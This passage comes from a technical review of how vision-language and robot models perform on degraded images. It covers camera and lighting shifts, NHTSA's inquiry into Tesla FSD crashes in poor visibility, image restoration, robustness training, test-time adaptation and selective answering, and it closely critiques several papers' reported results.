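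| Success rate (%) | Unchanged | Camera moved | New starting pose | Lighting | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 25.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 68.2 | 92.5 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 73.0 | 67.7 |
| Average of ten models | 90.6 | 28.5 | 30.5 | 61.0 | 67.5 |

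Moving the camera hurt the performance of all ten models more than changing the lighting or the background did. This is probably because a robot has to convert positions in the image into positions in space, and a model trained with a fixed camera can memorize how the two correspond. Changing the background doesn't affect that correspondence. The comparison is only approximate, because the camera movements and lighting changes may not have been equally severe.

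A second camera on the robot's wrist reduced the losses from camera movement and lighting changes. When the main camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT lost 37 points with the wrist camera and 79 without it. When the lighting changed, it lost 11 points with the wrist camera and 27 without it. When Fei and colleagues blacked out only the main camera, three models with wrist cameras still completed 43% to 67% of the tasks. With both views black, success fell almost to zero, so these tasks, unlike many driving questions, can't be done from the text alone.

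The models had also learned other shortcuts. Several coped well with extra objects in the scene but did much worse when the target was in a new place, as if they had memorized where to reach. Blank instructions left OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on one group of tasks almost unchanged. When the instruction changed from "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", success dropped nearly to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task.

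These results come from simulation and from models trained on a narrow set of tasks. A factory robot may avoid the worst losses if its camera never moves and can't be knocked out of position.

### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that plans a path from camera images and controls the car while a person supervises. Its crashes are relevant to a problem VLMs share: whether a system that depends on cameras can detect that its images have become unreliable and warn someone in time. The crashes are not evidence of how accurate GPT-6 or Qwen would be in fog, because FSD is not a general VLM and doesn't answer questions about pictures.

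The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system on 17 October 2024, after four reports of crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another caused a reported injury. The inquiry covers about 2.4 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). Tesla has repeatedly said the system cannot drive itself, according to ABC News' *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed*.

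On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which Sriram and Shepardson of Reuters describe as a required step before the agency can seek a recall. By then the inquiry covered nine crashes and 3.2 million vehicles, including newer model years. Six more incidents were under review.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) focuses on FSD's degradation detection system, which should recognize poor visibility and alert the driver. Tesla introduced this system in mid-2021, when it began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes with late or missing warnings, in which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

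Tesla started work on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. In April 2025, Tesla had said publicly that "direct photon counting", a new way of reading the camera sensors, eliminates the problem of glare. NHTSA notes this claim in the document that closed the first stage.

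NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, adds that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they needed to step in. Human supervision is a much weaker safeguard if the car gives the driver no sign of trouble. NHTSA asks how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also requests all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of relying on cameras alone.

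Nine crashes are enough to show that late and missing warnings happen on real roads, but not how often. The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. In a 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office pointed out that a car sends Tesla no data if a crash is severe enough to disable its communications, so the worst crashes may be the most likely to be missing.

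Calculating a crash rate for poor visibility would also require the distance driven in those conditions. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model. Those figures would allow an overall crash rate, but not a separate one for fog or glare.

NHTSA was still gathering evidence in August 2026. It gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the agency's questions, including those on individual crashes, photon counting and "Radar Saves Us", according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, dated 6 August.

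## Trials of repairing the image or adjusting the model

The three main ways to keep a model accurate on poor images are to clean up the image, train the model to handle such images, or adjust the model while it is in use. Researchers have measured gains from all three, but most are only a few points, and some attempts reduce accuracy. The table gives a rough summary.

| Remedy | What it changes | Effect on damaged images | Cost | Effect on clean images |
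|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restoration | The image | From +9 to −27 points on questions about text | Up to about a second per image | Lower scores in one study |
| Training for tolerance | The model, before use | +0.6 to +8.4 points for VLMs | Retraining, then little or nothing per image | Usually slightly better |
| Test-time adaptation | The model, its prompt or its memory, during use | Up to about 6 points in one trial, often nothing | From almost nothing to 16 times the computing time | Mixed |

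Users of a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 can only try restoration, because the other two remedies require access to the model's internal values.

### Restoring the image first

Xing and colleagues tested restoration on the damaged images that had produced their visual-quality paradox. They restored each image with a network suited to its kind of damage, then gave the result to the VLM. NAFNet treated noise and blur, and MWFormer treated snow and fog. Both convert a damaged image directly into a cleaner one. The researchers also tried three networks based on diffusion models, using DiffBIR for noise, SUPIR for blur and DA-CLIP for snow and fog. Diffusion models generate a new image and can add detail that the damaged one lacks.

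The two types of network gave very different results on TextVQA's questions about writing in photographs. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which scored 77.9% on the clean images.

| TextVQA accuracy (%) | Not restored | NAFNet or MWFormer | Diffusion network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 61.4 | 70.3 | 38.3 |
| Noise | 65.5 | 69.3 | 38.3 |
| Snow | 64.6 | 65.4 | 49.0 |
| Fog | 73.7 | 73.6 | 51.8 |
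| Defocus blur | 54.2 | 53.9 | 40.4 |

NAFNet recovered about half of the accuracy that Qwen2.5-VL had lost to motion blur, and 49% to 63% of what the other three models in the test had lost. It also helped Qwen2.5-VL and VLM-R1 with noise, but not the two LLaVA models. It did not help with defocus blur, perhaps because this version was trained to deblur using pictures of moving scenes.

Qwen2.5-VL scored 14 to 27 points lower on images repaired by the diffusion networks than on the damaged images, probably because the networks replaced unreadable letters with plausible guesses. The crisp print would also hide the blur that might have led a person or a model to distrust the label.

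Xing and colleagues give a more general explanation, which is that restoration networks produce images that look good to people rather than images that suit a model. They conclude that restoration recovers only a fraction of the lost performance and sometimes does harm. That is a fair summary, but recovering half of the loss from motion blur is worthwhile.

The test also made restoration easier than it would be in real use, because each image had only one kind of damage and the researchers knew which. Most of the poor product photographs taken by blind people had several faults, often including bad framing, which no restoration network can undo. Rotation is easy to correct, since software can reverse it exactly once the upright orientation is known.

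### Results that suggest a scoring fault

Some of the restoration scores are too implausible to use. Qwen2.5-VL and VLM-R1 each scored 0.00% on ScienceQA's image questions with all ten of their restored sets. These are multiple-choice questions, so random guessing would get many right. VLM-R1's overall ScienceQA score was also 32.92% all ten times, which is what would happen if the image questions had failed and the others had run normally. Probably either the restored images never loaded or the program couldn't read the answers.

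The scores on MMMU, a set of college exam questions, have a different problem. LLaVA-1.5 scored 28.7% on the original images, but exactly 31.0% after NAFNet or MWFormer had treated any of the five kinds of damage, and exactly 33.1% after any of the diffusion networks had. It is more likely that the model received the same input each time than that restoration made the images better than undamaged ones, whatever the damage was.

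The results contain smaller oddities too. VLM-R1's two scores on the MME benchmark are identical for blurred and restored images. On TextVQA, Qwen2.5-VL scored 38.28% on noisy images treated by DiffBIR and 38.29% on motion-blurred images treated by SUPIR, while LLaVA-1.6 scored 44.25% and 44.26%. These matches may be coincidence, but researchers should rerun the diffusion results before relying on their exact size.

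NAFNet's results on TextVQA look more reliable because they vary plausibly with the damage. The MathVista results are harder to judge. Fog had not lowered Qwen2.5-VL's score there, yet trying to remove the fog cut the score from 61.6% to 48.8%. The drop may reflect real harm to images that needed no repair, or another fault.

### The cost of restoration

Other evidence also suggests that restoring every image is a bad idea. In *Robust Vision-Language Models via Manifold-Adversarial Adapters*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found that restoration lowered scores across several VLM benchmarks. Different restoration networks also gave the same damaged image different textures and contrast.

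With the extra step, each image took nearly a second, about five times as long as with the VLM alone. A blind person who already spends several minutes getting a usable photograph might accept that delay, but it would be too long for use in a car.

A system could instead restore only the images that need it. *CLEAR* gives a model a restoration tool and instructs the model not to use it if the answer is visible despite the damage.

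### Latent denoising

Training avoids the delay because the developer does the work in advance. In the latent denoising method of Parikh and colleagues, the model practises on damaged visual tokens. At the standard settings, the method adds noise to 10% of the tokens and replaces another 2% with a blank. The noise goes mainly to prominent parts of the picture and the blanks to less prominent ones. A noisy token is

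z̃ = (1 − τ)z + τε

where z is the original token, ε is random noise and τ is a random number between 0 and 0.15. Even the noisiest token therefore keeps 85% of its original value.

A small extra network is then trained to recover the encoder's clean vectors from a middle layer of the language model. Besides the usual score for the answer's text, training rewards the model for getting each vector right, preserving the similarities between patches, and keeping different patches distinguishable. Doubling the share of noisy tokens lowered scores on most benchmarks, including a 7% drop on ChartQA.

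Parikh and colleagues compared each model with a version trained in the same way but without the denoising. They tested both versions on images with severe noise, blur, weather effects or digital damage such as compression. The training damaged tokens, not images, so the test follows Hendrycks and Dietterich's rule of using damage that the model was not trained on.

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B accuracy (%) | Clean | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
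|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA, ordinary training | 60.2 | 47.3 | 51.1 | 54.7 | 52.6 |
| GQA, latent denoising | 64.6 | 53.7 | 57.9 | 62.3 | 61.0 |
| TextVQA, ordinary training | 81.8 | 34.1 | 33.9 | 70.9 | 58.9 |
| TextVQA, latent denoising | 83.7 | 36.5 | 35.9 | 73.0 | 60.5 |
| ChartQA, ordinary training | 83.0 | 23.4 | 22.7 | 62.9 | 45.2 |
| ChartQA, latent denoising | 85.4 | 26.1 | 24.6 | 66.0 | 48.1 |

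Latent denoising improved every score, but it made the model more robust to damaged images on some benchmarks than on others. On GQA, which asks about objects and how they relate, the average drop from clean to damaged images shrank from 8.8 points with ordinary training to 5.9. On the three benchmarks that depend most on reading (TextVQA, ChartQA and OCRBench), the average drop shrank only from 39.1 points to 38.7, so the higher scores there came mostly from the model reading slightly better in general.

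On text, the denoised model's drops were not always smaller than the ordinary model's, although Parikh and colleagues describe them as consistently smaller. Digital damage, for example, lowered the denoised model's TextVQA score by 23.2 points and the ordinary model's by 22.9.

On clean images, Qwen2.5-VL improved on 17 of 18 benchmarks and LLaVA on 15 or all 18, depending on its encoder. Qwen2.5-VL also gained 2.0 points on the VizWiz photographs taken by blind people. It gained about as much on ordinary clean images, so the improvement may have nothing to do with the flaws in the photographs.

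The method requires retraining, in this case with 665,000 examples, so developers rather than users would have to apply it.

### Correcting the encoder's vectors

Li and colleagues' manifold-adversarial adapters are small networks that correct the vision encoder's internal representation of an image instead of its pixels. The researchers found that the more they damaged an image, the further the encoder's vectors moved from their clean values and the worse the VLM performed. They therefore used 75,000 pairs of clean and damaged images to train a correction that minimized this distance, measured as mean squared error. The correction reduced the distance, but the VLM performed worse with it than without it.

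This is surprising because, in the patching experiments of Piórczyński and colleagues, moving every token part of the way towards its clean value steadily improved accuracy. The difference is probably that patching uses the true clean values, while a correction in real use has to estimate them. If a blurred letter could be an O or a Q, the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is a weighted average of the two, which may not represent any letter. Li and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that the corrected vectors are nearer to the clean ones but fall outside the range that the language model has learned to interpret.

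Their solution adds a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell real clean vectors from corrected ones. The adapters train to minimize

L = L(distillation) + λ L(adversarial)

The first term keeps each corrected vector close to its clean counterpart. The second is smaller when the discriminator classifies corrected vectors as clean, and λ sets the weight of this term. Each layer of the encoder has its own adapter, which initially changes nothing. The rest of the VLM stays fixed, and the discriminator is used only during training.

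On the damaged images of R-Bench, the score rose only slightly, from 58.79 to 59.39, which would be about one more right answer in 170 questions. A simpler adapter trained with a discriminator reached 59.19, so the more elaborate design added little. The adapters maintained performance on clean images and took 17 milliseconds per image, less than a tenth of the VLM's running time.

Unlike latent denoising, the adapters were trained on damaged images, so their result is weaker evidence of how well they would handle unfamiliar kinds of damage. The failed first attempt may be the more useful finding, because it shows that a correction can improve an internal measure while making the answers worse.

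### RobustMedCLIP

Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025), in *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, tuned a model to handle damaged scans using only clean ones. Their model, RobustMedCLIP, is a version of BiomedCLIP, so it picks a label for an image and does not write answers. They used up to 10% of the labelled training images for several types of scan, on the theory that variety matters more than quantity.

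They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way to tune a large network with little computation. LoRA adds the product of two much narrower matrices, A and B, to each weight matrix W, so the layer uses W + AB. Only A and B change during training. They amounted to about 1% of the model's 87 million parameters, and training on blood cells took 1.6 hours.

| Accuracy, clean → damaged (%) | CLIP | BiomedCLIP | RobustMedCLIP |
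|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 17.8 → 18.4 | 8.6 → 8.3 | 80.1 → 42.7 |
| Retinal OCT | 24.3 → 24.9 | 20.7 → 22.1 | 67.7 → 48.2 |
| Chest X-rays | 37.5 → 37.0 | 37.5 → 38.0 | 60.9 → 50.8 |
| Mammograms | 41.1 → 42.2 | 46.9 → 48.6 | 60.7 → 60.6 |
| Retinal photographs | 78.3 → 78.8 | 20.9 → 21.0 | 79.4 → 71.6 |

RobustMedCLIP is far more accurate on damaged images of blood cells than BiomedCLIP, the model it was tuned from, but its accuracy still drops 37 points from clean images to damaged ones, so "robust" seems the wrong word for it. BiomedCLIP's accuracy barely dropped because it was already close to the 12.5% expected from random guessing among eight cell types. The tuning mainly taught the model the task. When the researchers raised the share of training images used from 7% to 10%, accuracy on clean images rose from 73.3% to 80.1%, while accuracy on damaged ones slipped from 44.8%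 to 42.7%.

RobustMedCLIP probably gives nearly every mammogram the same label, which would explain why its result looks perfectly robust. The only two labels are benign and malignant, and always choosing the more common one would score 60.43%. On clean mammograms, RobustMedCLIP's score is higher than that by one image out of 326. Another model in the study, UniMedCLIP, scored exactly 39.57% in every condition, as it would if it always chose the rarer label.

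The same reasoning applies to the retinal photographs, where a constant answer would score about 79%. RobustMedCLIP classifies two more clean photographs correctly than a constant answer would, and does clearly worse than a constant answer on damaged ones. On a second set of retinal photographs, with five grades of disease, tuning lowered accuracy on clean images from 18.0% to 12.8%. Imam and colleagues conclude that their model is more robust across types of scan, but the evidence supports this only for some types, and mostly in the sense that a model makes fewer mistakes once it has learned the task.

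### Episodic and online adaptation

*Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (Dong, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two forms of test-time adaptation. Episodic adaptation adjusts the model for one image or a small batch, then resets it before the next. Online adaptation adjusts the model over a stream of images and keeps what it has learned from earlier ones.

Since the images come without labels, a system needs some other sign that an adjustment is an improvement. Many methods use the entropy of the model's answer probabilities, which is zero when the model is certain and highest when every answer is equally likely. Test-time prompt tuning (TPT), an influential method from 2022, lowers the entropy of CLIP's predictions in six steps:

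1. Make 64 versions of the image, one almost unchanged and 63 with stronger alterations.
2. Have CLIP give each version a probability for every label.
3. Keep the versions with the lowest entropy, where CLIP is most confident.
4. Average the probabilities for those versions and calculate the entropy of the average.
5. Adjust the numbers that represent the text prompt, such as "a photo of a", to lower that entropy.
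6. Classify the almost unchanged version with the new prompt.

Because step 4 averages the predictions for the different versions, the entropy is low only if those predictions agree. If CLIP gives pears a probability of 100% for one version and peaches 100% for another, the average is 50% for each, which is the maximum entropy for two labels.

But none of the steps checks whether the answer is right. Suppose the average prediction is 70% for pears and 30% for peaches. An update that moves it to 85% and 15% lowers the entropy from 0.88 to 0.61 bits, whichever fruit is in the can. The method raises confidence whether or not the answer is right, but it improves accuracy only if CLIP tends to be right on the versions where it is most confident.

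### VQ-TTT and the case for adapting the image to the model

Xing and colleagues apply the same idea to VLMs that write answers, with a method called VQ-TTT (visual-quality test-time tuning). They argue that no single version of an image is best, because different models and tasks work better with different levels of detail, so a fixed restoration network can't suit them all. They prefer to set the image's sharpness according to the model's own response.

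The method puts an adjustable filter in front of the encoder:

v′ = (1 + b)v − b(v ∗ K)

Here v is the image and v ∗ K is a blurred copy of it. If b is zero, the image stays the same. A positive b subtracts some of the blurred copy, which sharpens the image, and a negative b mixes some in, which softens it. The system learns b and the width of the blur, along with about 100,000 LoRA parameters in the encoder's first two layers, by lowering the entropy of the model's answer.

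The mechanism is appealingly small, but Xing and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it fail on complex damage. The case for it also relies on the visual-quality paradox, which appeared mainly in weak models.

Their trial used only undamaged images, so it is not evidence that VQ-TTT helps with poor ones.

| Accuracy (%) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | With VQ-TTT | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | With VQ-TTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
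| MathVista | 23.3 | 24.4 | 26.5 | 27.5 |
| MMMU | 28.7 | 31.4 | 34.2 | 34.4 |
| ScienceQA, image questions | 64.9 | 65.4 | 71.3 | 71.9 |
| TextVQA | 58.2 | 58.7 | 63.8 | 63.9 |

Most of these gains are small enough to be due to chance. Adding noise alone had raised LLaVA-1.6's MathVista score to 29.8%, more than VQ-TTT did. The largest gain, 2.7 points on MMMU, is in the same column as the suspicious restoration scores.

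The first version of the paper also reports improvements of "up to" 4.5% in one place and 8.6% in another. Neither figure matches a gain in its results. The only 8.6 in the results is a drop in LLaVA-1.5's score on the reasoning part of MME.

The adjustment may take more computation than the number of parameters suggests. Xing and colleagues say it takes a single forward pass, but lowering the entropy requires calculating how each parameter affects the answer. Because the filter comes first, that calculation has to run back through the whole language model and the encoder.

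Some studies have tested VLMs that write answers on damaged images, but they used other methods. The weighted correction that Piórczyński and colleagues tried in 2026 helped with some kinds of damage but not others. Visual evidence augmentation made only some driving models more robust to glare.

### "The Illusion of Progress?"

The best comparison of test-time methods, *The Illusion of Progress?*, has discouraging results. Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers often copy rival methods' scores from earlier papers, even though those experiments may have used different prompts or versions of CLIP. They reran eight episodic and seven online methods with the same models, prompt and order of images. They used ten datasets that require fine distinctions, such as between pet breeds or aircraft models, and five based on ImageNet.

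The table gives selected results. Accuracy and calibration error are for a version of CLIP built on ResNet-50, but the times are for the ViT-B/16 version.

| Method | Form | Accuracy, fine distinctions (%) | Accuracy, ImageNet sets (%) | Calibration error, fine distinctions (%) | Seconds per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | 55.8 | 44.2 | 5.7 | 71 |
| TPT | Episodic | 57.8 | 47.2 | 11.3 | 442 |
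| C-TPT | Episodic | 57.4 | 46.2 | 6.6 | 442 |
| ZERO | Episodic | 55.8 | 47.5 | – | 384 |
| TDA | Online | 58.1 | 45.8 | 9.2 | 74 |
| BoostAdapter | Online | 58.6 | 48.1 | 17.3 | 188 |
| ECALP | Online | 59.4 | 46.1 | 32.2 | 78 |

No later episodic method beat TPT on the fine distinctions, and the best of them beat it by only 0.3 points on the ImageNet sets. Online methods did slightly better, beating TPT by at most 1.6 points on the fine distinctions and 0.9 on the ImageNet sets. These are small gains for several years of new methods, though some of the newer ones need far less time and memory. TPT took six times as long as plain CLIP and used ten times as much memory, whereas TDA added almost nothing to either. DynaPrompt, the slowest method, took 16 times as long as CLIP.

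The methods transferred poorly to SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP with a different training objective. Without them, SigLIP scored 73.9% on the fine distinctions. TPT raised this to 74.1%, but the other six methods in that test lowered it, one of them to 68.9%. On the ImageNet sets, however, ZERO raised SigLIP's average from 69.0% to 73.5%.

Greater accuracy often came with less reliable confidence, as expected from methods that reward confidence. ECALP had the highest accuracy on the fine distinctions, but its calibration error there was more than five times CLIP's, and on the ImageNet sets the error reached 53%. C-TPT, which includes a term designed to protect calibration, harmed it much less but also gained less accuracy.

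Episodic methods also made CLIP slightly worse at recognizing images that belonged to none of the available categories, with AUROC falling from 66.2% to between 62.1% and 65.6%. A system that must decide when to decline to answer could lose more from these side effects than it gains in accuracy.

Adaptation also does not reliably add to the benefits of training. Four of the eight episodic methods reduced the accuracy of MaPLe, a version of CLIP tuned on labelled images. C-TPT was the only episodic method that helped with TeCoA, which trains CLIP to withstand deliberate attacks.

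Some of Sheng and colleagues' choices may be unfair to newer methods. Most tests used a single prompt wording, but on one collection a method called ZERO gained 3.1 points with several wordings, compared with 0.9 for unadapted CLIP. The comparison also leaves out methods that use a language model or an image generator. Favouritism is not an obvious worry, since one of the methods that failed to beat TPT was the researchers' own.

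A larger limitation is that the study tested image classifiers on changes of dataset, such as sketches or satellite pictures, and did not test blur, noise, poor lighting or any model that writes answers. It is therefore only indirect evidence on whether adaptation would help a VLM read a blurred label. Entropy is probably a weak guide there too, because VQ-TTT relies on it in the same way.

### Drift

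Mistakes can also build up during online adaptation. Many online methods store earlier images that the model labelled confidently, along with the labels it guessed. The model's answer for a new image then depends partly on how similar that image is to the stored ones. A confident mistake therefore stays in memory and can lead the model to give similar images the same wrong label.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Reliable Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models under Visual Variations*, found this happening in existing methods, where the share of stored images with the right label fell as a test went on. Their own method, ReTA, compares each image with several differently worded descriptions of each category, and gives priority in the memory to images on which the descriptions agree. They report that more of the stored images had the right label and that accuracy improved.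 However, all the descriptions are compared with the same image vector, so if damage to the image distorts that vector, they could all agree on the wrong category.

Sheng and colleagues found some severe failures. DPE, an online method, cut TeCoA's average accuracy from 36.2% to 18.2%, and its accuracy on pet breeds from 76.0% to 2.8%. In another test, the researchers mixed deliberately altered images into the stream, and one method's accuracy on ordinary satellite pictures fell from 35.8% to 14.8%, below the 23.1% that CLIP scored without adaptation. The altered images were attacks, but the result shows how much bad examples in the memory can lower accuracy on good images.

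The same satellite pictures also show why people want online adaptation. Without the altered images, that method improved on CLIP by more than 12 points. It had a long run of similar pictures and only ten categories to learn, which are close to ideal conditions.

Conditions are often less steady in real use. Someone might photograph tins in a dim kitchen and then in a brightly lit shop, where what the system had learned from the dim pictures could be useless or harmful. Continual adaptation is meant for changing conditions, but it needs a way to determine when to discard what was learned earlier. In a service with many users, one person's blurred photographs could also affect another person's answers unless each had a separate memory. A hospital that had tested a model in January could not assume that the results still applied to the adapted version in June. Developers can limit the drift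 by resetting the model to its original state at intervals, but this also removes anything useful it had learned.

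## Trials of systems that recognise a poor image and act on it

Restoring every image can do more harm than good, so a system may do better by acting only when a fault is likely to cause a wrong answer. Systems that work this way have raised accuracy by about 1 to 3 percentage points in trials. Predicting which answers will be wrong is the hard part, because many poor photographs still lead to correct answers.

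### From a fault to a response

Such a system checks the image for faults, judges whether they matter for the question, and then chooses a response. Suppose a photograph of a soup can is slightly blurred, so that the brand name is legible but the small print is not. If the user asks for the brand, the system should simply answer. If the user asks whether the soup is low in sodium, it has several options:

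- Rotate or enhance the image, if the words are sideways or faint but still there.
- Crop the image, if the words are sharp but resizing would make them too small.
- Ask for another photograph, if the words are out of frame or too blurred to read.
- Abstain, if another photograph is impossible or has not helped.
- Pass the question to a person, if a mistake would be serious and there is time.

Rotation and cropping are worth trying early because the user doesn't have to do anything. Cropping can help a lot with small print. Some Claude models would shrink the 30-pixel letters in the soup photograph to 9 pixels. A crop of 1,200 × 900 pixels around the label needs 1,419 patches, which is within those models' limit of 1,568, so the letters would keep their full height. But the system has to find the right part of the label first.

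### Robust-R1

Tang and colleagues trained a model, Robust-R1, to reason about image faults before answering. It identifies each fault and its effect, then infers what the undamaged picture would have shown.

The data came from 11,000 examples in A-OKVQA, a set of questions that require general knowledge as well as a picture, with 1,000 kept for validation. A program added random combinations of 16 kinds of damage to the images, and GPT-4o wrote the reasoning. Qwen2.5-VL-3B was first trained to imitate a quarter of the training examples, then trained on the rest through reinforcement learning, which favours whichever of the model's attempts earn the highest reward. The vision encoder and projector stayed fixed, so any improvement had to come from the language model.

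The reward has two parts. The first compares each fault the model names with each fault actually present:

- same type: 1 − |s − s*|, where s is the strength the model gives and s* is the true strength
- different type: −1

If an image has blur of strength 0.6, a model that reports blur of strength 0.5 scores 0.9, and one that reports noise loses a point. The second part of the score is 1 − |L − L*| ÷ L*, where L is the length of the model's reasoning and L* is the length of GPT-4o's reasoning, which is longer for more badly damaged images.

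Neither part checks whether the answer is right. Taken literally, the published formula also penalises a correct description of several faults, because it compares every named fault with every true one. A model that correctly named all three faults in an image would gain 3 points for the matches and lose 6 for the mismatched pairs. The code may handle this differently.

GPT-4o also had the correct answer when it wrote the reasoning, so Robust-R1 may have learned to describe details as if they were visible.

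The next table compares Robust-R1 with the model it was built from, on clean images and at the heaviest damage.

| Accuracy (%), clean → damaged | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Drop | Robust-R1 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMB | 80.60 → 74.50 | 6.10 | 81.41 → 75.35 | 6.06 |
| MMStar | 54.73 → 48.66 | 6.07 | 56.86 → 49.53 | 7.33 |
| RealWorldQA | 65.22 → 60.65 | 4.57 | 67.71 → 63.26 | 4.45 |

Robust-R1 is more accurate throughout, but image damage lowers its accuracy about as much as before, and more on MMStar. Tang and colleagues report a "markedly smaller performance drop compared to all baselines", but their results contradict this. The other four models in this comparison (Gemma3-4B, InternVL-4B, TeCoA and Robust CLIP) had smaller drops than Robust-R1 on all three benchmarks, though they also started with lower accuracy.

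On the damaged images of R-Bench, Robust-R1 scored 50.2 out of 100, compared with 48.5 for Qwen2.5-VL, 47.1 for InternVL and 46.5 for Gemma. Three models built for robustness scored 18 to 37. They are weak baselines, because Qwen2.5-VL outscored them without extra training.

The best evidence for the method comes from tests that removed parts of it. Training on the same data without the reasoning lowered the R-Bench score to 44.7, below that of the original model. Without the reward for identifying faults, the score was 48.8, about 1.4 points lower than with the full method. It remains unclear whether the gain comes from naming the faults, since ordinary step-by-step reasoning about the picture might have worked as well.

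### Repairing an image only when the question needs it

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DocIntent*, built a system for photographed documents that needs no training. It works in a cycle:

1. The VLM looks at the image and the question, and answers if it judges that it can.
2. If not, it names the fault that does most to prevent an answer, and a tool treats that fault. The tools can deblur, flatten, rotate or relight a page, and remove shadows or the ripple patterns that appear in photographs of screens.
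3. The VLM compares the text relevant to the question before and after the repair.
4. If the text has become harder to read, the system discards the repair and stops using that tool. Either way, it returns to step 1.

The researchers tested it on WildDoc, which has photographs of each document taken under four real conditions. Consistency measures how reliably a model answers the same question across all four.

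| WildDoc (%) | Average score | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.5 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B with DocIntent | 71.6 | 55.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0 | 75.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with DocIntent | 84.3 | 80.0 |

Both models improved on documents, charts and tables. The gains closed about 10% of the gap to a perfect score for Qwen and 8% for Gemini. Some of the improvement may come from the model processing the page several times rather than from the repairs.

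The system's weak point is step 1, because a model that confidently misreads a blurred number never uses the repair tools. The same model also judges the repairs, so it may accept a sharper picture in which the tool has changed a digit.

*CLEAR* uses a model's mistakes to teach it when to repair an image. The team damaged images and recorded whether their base model, Bagel, could still answer questions about them. Training examples showed a direct answer where Bagel had succeeded, and showed the model regenerating visual detail before answering where it had failed. The researchers used 24,000 examples, half of each kind, and then trained the model further with rewards mainly for correct answers.

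This is a better target than image quality because a poor image that the model can still answer correctly from counts as needing no repair. The labels are imperfect, though, since Bagel might have failed some of the questions even with clean images.

### Vision-language models as judges of medical image quality

A hospital could use a VLM to reject poor scans before anyone relies on them. *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (Ouaari, Vorwalder and Pfeifer, 2026) tested 16 open VLMs, five of them medical, by having them rate image quality from 1 to 5. The images included X-rays, mammograms, retinal scans and blood cells, with seven kinds of damage at five levels of severity.

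Pixelation lowered the average score by 20.6%, from about 3.33 to 2.65, while changes in brightness, which mostly preserve detail, lowered it by 0.8%. But some models gave damaged images higher scores than clean ones. Impulse noise raised InternVL-14B's scores for one set of mammograms by 31.4%. Ouaari and colleagues suggest that the model mistook the noise for medically relevant features, such as small calcium deposits.

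The models also used the scale very differently. On clean images, LLaVA-Mistral-7B gave an average score of 1.5 and MedGemma-27B gave 4.0. A rule that rejected anything below 3 would discard most clean images with the first model and probably few with the second. The scores of InternVL-8B and InternVL-14B had a correlation of 0.83, so a related model doesn't provide a fully independent check.

Accompanying text changed the verdicts even when the image stayed the same. Saying that a clean image came from a "high world class medical institution" raised the average score by 17.2%, while saying it came from an old device lowered the score by 14.7%. Mentioning an old device had about 70% of the effect of actually pixelating the image. For both MedGemma models, the reduction was nearly 38%.

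InternVL-8B's scores for one set of mammograms rose by 95.6% on average across all the added sentences, including unflattering ones such as "taken by a medical student". This suggests that the model was reacting partly to the presence of an extra sentence, not only to its meaning. A neutral, irrelevant sentence would be a useful control.

A hospital can avoid much of this problem by leaving such details out of the prompt. It would still need to compare the scores with doctors' judgements, because Ouaari and colleagues compared each model only with its own ratings of clean images.

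### Coverage and selective accuracy

When a system can decline to answer, accuracy alone is no longer enough to judge it. Two measures are needed:

coverage = questions answered ÷ all questions

selective accuracy = right answers ÷ questions answered

A system can usually raise its selective accuracy by answering less often, so selective accuracy and the share of images answered are each hard to interpret alone. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, GPT-4.1 captioned 1,859 product photographs and was correct on 718 of the 729 good ones and 846 of the 1,130 poor ones. The table applies four rules to those results to show how large the trade-off can be.

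| Rule | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Right answers lost | Wrong answers avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 84.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Decline photographs with two or more faults | 64.0% | 92.4% | 465 | 205 |
| Decline every poor photograph | 39.2% | 98.5% | 846 | 284 |
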